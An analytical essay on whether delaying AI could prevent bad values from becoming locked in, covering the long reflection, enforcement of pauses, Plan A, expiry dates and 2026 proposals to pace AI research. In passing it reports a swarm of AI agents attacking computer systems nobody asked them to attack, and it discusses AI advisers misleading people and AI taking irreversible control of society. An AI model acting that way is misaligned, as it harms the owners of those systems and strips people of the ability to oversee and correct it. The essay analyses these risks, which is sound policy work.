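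### The long reflection

Some philosophers would take much more than a few decades. They propose a long reflection, in which humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and similar disasters, then work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling the galaxy. In *The Precipice*, Ord suggested that this might take centuries or more. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), gives "perhaps tens of thousands of years", and MacAskill once mentioned a million.

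Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, argues against a long reflection on the grounds that irreversible change is normal and seldom comes from one big decision. He argues that millions of small choices about work, family and technology add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a far more powerful and intrusive authority than preventing nuclear war would, and Hanson thinks that authority could fairly be called a "world government".

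The reflection would also change its participants. After a few centuries of little but discussion, many would come to see a static world as right and even ideal. Finally, if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it indefinitely, causing the lock-in it was meant to prevent.

Ord replied in the discussion of Dai's essay that Hanson was attacking a straw man. Neither Ord nor MacAskill has proposed banning all change until the reflection is over. They would postpone only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading humanity across the galaxy, until people could be confident that the risk was low or unavoidable. Safer tools could keep improving in the meantime. Ord also doesn't want a formal process, since that might increase the chance of getting stuck. He imagines perhaps thousands more years of the messy mixture of philosophy, politics,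 religion and civil society that has improved morality over the past three thousand.

This answers much of Hanson's second and third objections, because a changing society that doesn't have to reach an official consensus is less likely to stagnate. It doesn't fully answer the first. Even without superintelligence, a thousand years of small choices could produce a future that nobody chose, and somebody would still have to enforce the ban on the radical steps throughout.

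Hanson quotes another critic, Felix Stocker, who doubts that humanity could make itself safe without first taking the kind of momentous decision that the reflection is supposed to come before. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style article *Long reflection* raises a similar worry, that measures to reduce existential risk often close off options, so humanity may not be able to finish making itself safe before it starts reflecting. Dai, who shares much of Ord's outlook, also doubts that safety can come first. Dai argues that humanity won't be safe until it has largely corrected its faults, because until then it might go off course or stop too early out of overconfidence. Ord would still deal with the immediate dangers first, and expects most traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

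Part of the disagreement may be about what people want from the future. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion, includes the suggestion that Hanson isn't trying to make the far future good by present standards. Someone without that goal has little to gain from a reflection designed to achieve it.

Ord's hope rests on three thousand years of moral progress, but the slowdowns people now propose are far shorter. If progress had been steady, a ten-year delay would bring about a third of one per cent as much improvement as those three thousand years did. Progress has probably been faster lately, but a case for a ten-year delay still can't rest on the benefits of reflecting for thousands of years.

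### Values can also get worse

Dai admits that moral progress is somewhat mysterious, so nobody can be sure it will continue. One reader of the essay didn't find it mysterious. In the reader's view, technology made decency easier, since a rich person today can run a household without slaves, and mass media made it more rewarding, since public figures suffer if they seem cruel. The reader pointed to factory farming as a sign that people haven't become much kinder underneath.

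If that explanation is right, slowing technology could slow moral progress as well. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, whom Tomašev and colleagues cite, found that people who grow up in security put more weight on freedom and self-expression, while scarcity favours conformity. Delaying the wealth that AI might create could keep more people poor and insecure for longer. But a fast transition that put many people out of work might have the same effect.

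Ideas can also spread for reasons other than merit. A reader of Hanson's post warned that a long reflection might favor whichever beliefs spread most easily. Another of Dai's readers half-seriously suggested locking in the values of 2026, in case some all-consuming ideology took over later, but admitted that earlier societies following the same rule would have preserved wives' obedience to their husbands.

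Without something that favours better values over worse ones, extra time only makes the outcome harder to predict. It might do harm on average, if good values are as rare as Moorhouse and MacAskill believe and present values are already better than most. One commenter on Dai's essay thought that criticism from other people has been the force favouring better values, because individuals rarely correct themselves but a large network of people with different blind spots can point out one another's errors. The same commenter worried that a few AI systems, all prone to giving similar answers, could come to dominate that network. Whether extra years improved people's values might then depend on how much of their arguing was still with other people.

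## Whether delay could lock in something worse, and which delays avoid that

A long ban on AI could itself lock in poor values, even if it was meant to prevent that. To enforce it, governments would have to stop every company and country that wanted to build AI, and they might keep the powers they acquired for that purpose.

### The powers a long ban would need

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) gives two reasons to oppose a pause. Governments probably couldn't agree on a worldwide pause, and if they did, enforcing it would require a global authority that would make permanent tyranny much more likely. Belrose refers readers to Barnett, who took part in the same debate, for the details of the second argument.

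*Pause For Thought* describes a pause in which governments ban only the most powerful models, for example those trained with more computing power than OpenAI's GPT-4. Governments would enforce the ban at home by tracking high-performance chips, and abroad by refusing to export them.

Barnett worries that the agreement would become harder to maintain over time. Advanced AI could make a country enormously rich, so every government would be tempted to break the agreement. Governments haven't eliminated tax havens, where the reward for not cooperating is much smaller. Cheating would also get easier. In 2023 Barnett estimated that 10²⁴ computing operations, which might eventually be enough to train an AI with human abilities, cost about $1 million. The price of computation has halved roughly every two or three years since 1945, so if an international ban made chips ten times as expensive, ordinary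 progress could cancel the increase within a decade.

Better algorithms would reduce the cost further. In computer vision, the computing power needed for a given result has halved about every nine months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 10,000 in ten years. A ban would slow this progress, but small teams can also find better algorithms. To stop them, governments would have to police research and perhaps ordinary speech. Barnett concludes that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state. The distrust created by that state might remain even if it eventually allowed AI, much as decades of communist rule still affect how people vote in eastern Germany.

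Short pauses can also become long ones. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. But scientists who stopped recombinant DNA research in 1974 soon resumed it. Barnett expects an AI pause to be more like the German case, because nobody will be able to prove that a powerful AI is safe. A pause to improve a society's values would be even harder to end, since no test could show that the society had become wise enough.

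Defenders of a slowdown reply that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has kept most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, even though no world government enforces it. They also think most countries would rather give up a ban than accept a police state, in which case the ban would fail without producing a tyranny.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China, tries to avoid a central authority. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), each country would regulate its own companies and let the other countries verify that it was doing so. This looks feasible for now because about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres, which countries could declare to one another. The first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion. Such a system might support a ten-year slowdown, but it would be far less useful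 for a century-long ban, because a computer powerful enough to run dangerous AI might by then fit in a house.

### How much risk of tyranny is too much?

The strong world government in *Beyond Existential Risk* removes a 1 per cent risk of extinction but makes the whole future 5 per cent less valuable. If an undamaged future is worth 1, humanity can expect 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. The example takes for granted that the damage is permanent. Suppose instead that the government has a probability q of entrenching itself, and otherwise gives up its powers once the danger has passed, with no lasting harm. The expected value of the future with the government is then

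1 − 0.05 × q,

which is more than 0.99 whenever q is below one in five. The same institution could be a good idea or a terrible one, depending on whether people could get rid of it later.

An authority set up to enforce a delay in AI poses the same problem. In the earlier example of a ten-year delay, better values raised the expected value of the future by 0.2 per cent. If permanent rule by the authority would lose 5 per cent of that value, the delay is worthwhile only if the chance of such rule is below 4 per cent. If it would lose half, the chance must be below 0.4 per cent. Belrose roughly guessed that a global pause, if it worked, would have a 30 to 40 per cent chance of leading to tyranny. If the chance is close to that, the pause would do far more harm than good.

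But a race to build AI could also end in tyranny, so the calculation should count only how much a delay changes that risk. Suppose a race has a 20 per cent chance of leading to a permanent autocracy that loses half the future's value, and a careful slowdown has an 18 per cent chance, including the risk from its own enforcers. The slowdown then gains 1 per cent of the future's value, five times as much as the improvement in values did. These percentages are invented, but the result depends heavily on which danger is greater. Belrose is more afraid of the power governments would need to stop AI. Dickens and Kokotajlo are more afraid of the power AI would give to whoever won the race, and both think it could end democracy.

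### Letting someone worse take the lead

A pause by only some countries wouldn't require a world government, but those countries might lose their influence over how AI develops. Belrose expects the least cautious researchers to move to countries without a pause, or to work for them remotely. Illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad. Governments outside the agreement would invest heavily while they had a chance to get ahead, and countries inside it might go to war to stop them. A Western pause could therefore let people who cared less about both safety and freedom shape the first settled arrangement after the transition.

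Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a similar fear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first.

A pause could also make later progress more sudden. Belrose points out that most proposals for a pause would restrict training but not the development of better chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, the same budget would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after 20 years. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, AI could improve very quickly and one company or country might end up far ahead of everyone else, which is one of the dangers a slowdown is supposed to prevent.

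Plan A deals with this by making the growth in computing power reversible. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal collapsed, countries should destroy the data centres they had built since signing it. They would then resume the race roughly where they had left off. But it would be hard to make governments destroy their most valuable equipment just when they had stopped trusting one another.

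Kokotajlo also doubts that China would overtake an America that slowed down alone, because Chinese companies rely so much on American advances that they would slow down too. Dickens argues in a comment on *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* that power-hungry people would win any struggle to control superintelligence, whichever side they were on. If so, people who want good values to prevail gain little by helping their own country stay ahead. But a democracy with divided powers might restrain such people better than a dictatorship would.

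In Forethought's essay on how to improve the future, MacAskill suggests that a country could build a lead and then use it to slow down at the crucial time. This needs no treaty, but a country that is one year ahead can stop for only a year before a rival catches up. This approach also leaves one country extremely powerful. MacAskill therefore prefers a leading country in which several companies share the power, a coalition of democracies, or a project that includes the whole world.

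Rivals might also hold back if each expected the other to retaliate. MacAskill treats the problem as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gains by racing while the other holds back, but both do better if neither races. For example, suppose each country gets 3 points a round when both hold back and 1 point when both race, and a country that races alone gets 5. A country that cheats once gets 5 points, then 1 point in every later round because its rival no longer trusts it. If there is a probability d of another round each time, holding back is at least as good as cheating when

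3 ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 5 + d ÷ (1 − d),

which means that d must be at least one half. Cooperation is possible as long as the future matters enough to both sides. MacAskill thinks that spies would discover cheating fairly soon, which helps. But if one successful sprint could win the whole contest, the cheater might not have to face another round.

### Pausing now

Dickens expects a worldwide pause to be easier to achieve than solving every post-alignment problem in the few years that may remain. A pause is attractive as a way to avoid locking in poor values because it would come before anyone had overwhelming power and while people still did most of their own thinking.

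Wei Dai wants a pause now mainly because AI may learn to persuade people before it learns to do philosophy well. Dai also rejects the assumption that humanity can pause only once. An early pause would set a precedent and create mechanisms for later ones. If the early pause lasted until researchers could build AI with good philosophical and strategic judgement, later pauses would also achieve more.

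The main critic of this plan is Tom Davidson, who co-wrote a study of how small groups could use AI to seize power. Davidson also wants the world to prepare to slow down to deal with problems other than alignment, but he thinks political support for pausing is limited and should be saved for when a pause would do the most good. He believes a pause just after GPT-4's release in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing useful. An early pause that seemed to achieve nothing could make people less willing to accept another.

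In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei agrees that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn how powerful AI agents misbehave by studying models that could barely act as agents. This is a good point about safety, but it applies less to values. Citizens could have spent the last three years arguing about who should control AI or how to divide resources in space, and they didn't need a more capable model to do so.

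An early pause would also have to last the longest to achieve what its supporters want. Dai thinks some of the problems could take decades to solve, so the arguments about surveillance, cheaper chips and indefinite extension apply fully to Dai's version, though they hardly apply to a pause of a year or two.

### Slowing down once AI can help

Davidson's guess that a later pause could do ten times as much good depends on AI being able to speed up the work, including philosophy. Bostrom's models also support a late pause, but for technical safety reasons. For the same total delay, Davidson prefers a steady slowdown to a stop, because slowing down would let developers deal with problems as they arise.

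MacAskill lists several ways of going slower at this stage. A leading country could stop its AI companies from pooling their chips, which would otherwise give the largest training runs about three times as much computing power. It could require human approval for important steps in AI research, or safety tests for any AI that helps to build other AI. It could also give AI systems a right to payment for their work, which would make automated research more expensive. Countries could also limit how many chips or power stations they build each year. Because power stations are easy to see, one country could adopt a limit first and invite its rival to do the same.

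Plan A is an ambitious example of such a slowdown. Countries would keep improving AI until the mid-2030s, then pause once it was better than top human experts. By then many companies in several countries would have reached that level, so no single company would control all the most capable AIs. The economy would still roughly double every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 per cent of Americans would have jobs. Kokotajlo expects ideologies and political parties to change quickly too. Even with this slowdown, people would have much less time to adapt to each new technology than they had in the past.

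The greatest risk in waiting to slow down is waiting too long. AI may become most useful to philosophers in the same months that it becomes most useful for a coup. Slowing down then would require whoever controls the best system to give up an advantage just as it was becoming decisive, and they could easily persuade themselves that they needed only a little more progress first. A late slowdown would also help much less if the AI advisers misled the people who consulted them. Davidson's remedy for the danger of a coup is to make sure any slowdown also prevents power from becoming concentrated.

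### Postponing only what can't be undone

People could also let AI continue to advance and delay only decisions that would be hard to reverse. This would not delay new medicines, so it would avoid much of the harm that slowing AI would do to people alive today. It also wouldn't require governments to control research.

MacAskill's simplest proposal is that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted this for every law. In a letter to James Madison, he argued that the Earth belongs to the living and that each constitution should lapse after 19 years. MacAskill thinks expiry dates are most useful where nobody yet knows the right answer, as with the rights of AI systems or the ownership of space.

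Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, shows that temporary agreements can work. Its members began with interim agreements and after five years started to negotiate permanent ones, which came into force four years later. MacAskill reports that the temporary start helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join. An AI project could begin in the same way, but its weaker members, unlike Intelsat's, could not count on still having something to bargain with nine years later, because one member might control a superintelligence by then.

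Choosing the expiry date is difficult when technology is accelerating. If AI produced a century of technological progress in ten years, a law with a 20-year limit would last through two centuries' worth of change. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after the world's computers had done a set amount of computation. People would also have to decide what happens if they can't agree on a replacement. If a ban on claiming other star systems lapsed during a dispute, the race to claim them could begin at once.

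Countries could limit claims in space with anything from an outright ban to a rule that other nations must approve each claim. The limits might apply only in certain circumstances, for example once an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. The United States currently takes a permissive view of private mining in space, and MacAskill admits that governments don't take such limits seriously, presumably because they consider rapid expansion into space almost impossible in the next few decades. But a clause in a new treaty requiring international agreement before anyone claims resources beyond the solar system might meet little resistance now, while nobody expects to make such a claim.

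In February 2026, MacAskill's *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* proposed combining this approach with a short pause. A panel of experts, aided by technical tests, would decide when AI had crossed an agreed threshold. The United States would then stop developing frontier AI for one month and hold an international convention. Any country that also verifiably paused could send delegates. They would draft treaties on AI development, resources on Earth and in space, the protection of democracy, people's economic power after machines had replaced their labour, and the rights of digital beings.

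MacAskill wants the convention to happen late enough for AI to help the delegates, but before any country has an unbeatable lead. The timing makes sense, but a month is very short for a convention. Half of the national constitutions that Ginsburg and colleagues studied took more than ten months to write, and each covered only one country. The delegates would have a better chance if they followed Intelsat's example and agreed on interim rules and a date for reconsidering them.

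Postponing irreversible decisions preserves the chance to correct mistakes about values, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will use that chance. It also does nothing to slow a company or government that is trying to seize power, since a dictator with a loyal robot army could ignore an expiry date, so preventing a coup requires other measures. It is still the least risky of the three kinds of delay, because people who postponed the wrong decision could usually change their minds.

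### What the proposals of 2026 are for

Slowing AI has gained powerful supporters in 2026, though most of them are mainly concerned with safety. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Governments could use such tools to gain time for alignment or for better political decisions.

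Amodei took up the phrase in September. His essay gives two main reasons for slowing down: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thinks one or two extra years for alignment research would greatly reduce the danger. He adds more briefly that society should have a say in how people use AI, and that slowing down would allow more public debate. This is close to the lock-in case for slowing down, since public debate is one way values might improve, but he treats it as an additional benefit.

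In November, Part 2 set out five principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic will begin with a voluntary 14-day wait, and has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the 14-day wait could become longer.

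Häggström was scathing about the 14 days. He had earlier compared AI companies to a driver going 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had understood Amodei to be suggesting that the driver slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he revises the 50 to 85 and repeats that the driver should stop.

Häggström supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months. The real delay would probably be shorter, since researchers could keep working with older models while they waited. The proposed law might provide something like the extra year that Amodei wants for alignment. Although it wouldn't need a police state, it would cover very little of the decades that Dai thinks some philosophical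 problems may take.

A speed limit on AI development also gives power to whoever sets it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slowdown. Even if Amodei is sincere, the leading company has an interest in rules that preserve its position. Anyone worried about lock-in has a further reason to want independent regulators, because rules that protect today's leader could help make its advantage permanent.

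Plan A comes closest to giving lock-in as a reason for delay. It aims to gain time for alignment, share the benefits of AI, and keep a few people from acquiring unprecedented power. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish how they train their models, partly so that everyone knows what values the companies are giving them. The plan's emphasis on reversibility is about computing power rather than laws or moral beliefs. But by spreading AI among many companies and countries, the plan would make it harder for one group to impose its values by force.

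Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if governments do adopt it, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that Plan A, the proposal that could help most with lock-in, is much less likely to happen than a modest speed limit.

### Handing decisions to AI

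A slowdown would only postpone the question of whether people should ever let AI make society's most important decisions. AI leaders began to argue about this question at the end of November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some people at Anthropic think humanity will eventually hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against giving up human control, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026).

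Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He also distinguished between an AI that governs people and one that carries out a task, such as driving a car. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*).

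All of these leaders say publicly that people should stay in charge, so the dispute is partly about which of them mean it. This matters for lock-in because MacAskill and Assadi count a transfer of control to AI, voluntary or not, among the events that could fix the long-term future. The transfer might turn out well if the AI had better values than its makers, but otherwise people might have no way to take their power back.

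The distinction between governing and carrying out tasks is useful, but giving AI a long series of tasks can amount to giving it control. Anthropic said that Claude already wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code in September. That is still carrying out tasks, since the company can decide what code it wants. But if AI also drafted a country's laws, advised its ministers and commanded its police robots, voters might no longer be able to judge when to overrule it, even if they kept the legal right to do so.

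Expiry dates could help too. A parliament could let an AI system manage the courts or the electricity grid for five years, after which the permission would end unless the parliament renewed it. The decision would stay reversible only if enough people still knew how to do the work, or if another AI that didn't share the first one's flaws could take over.
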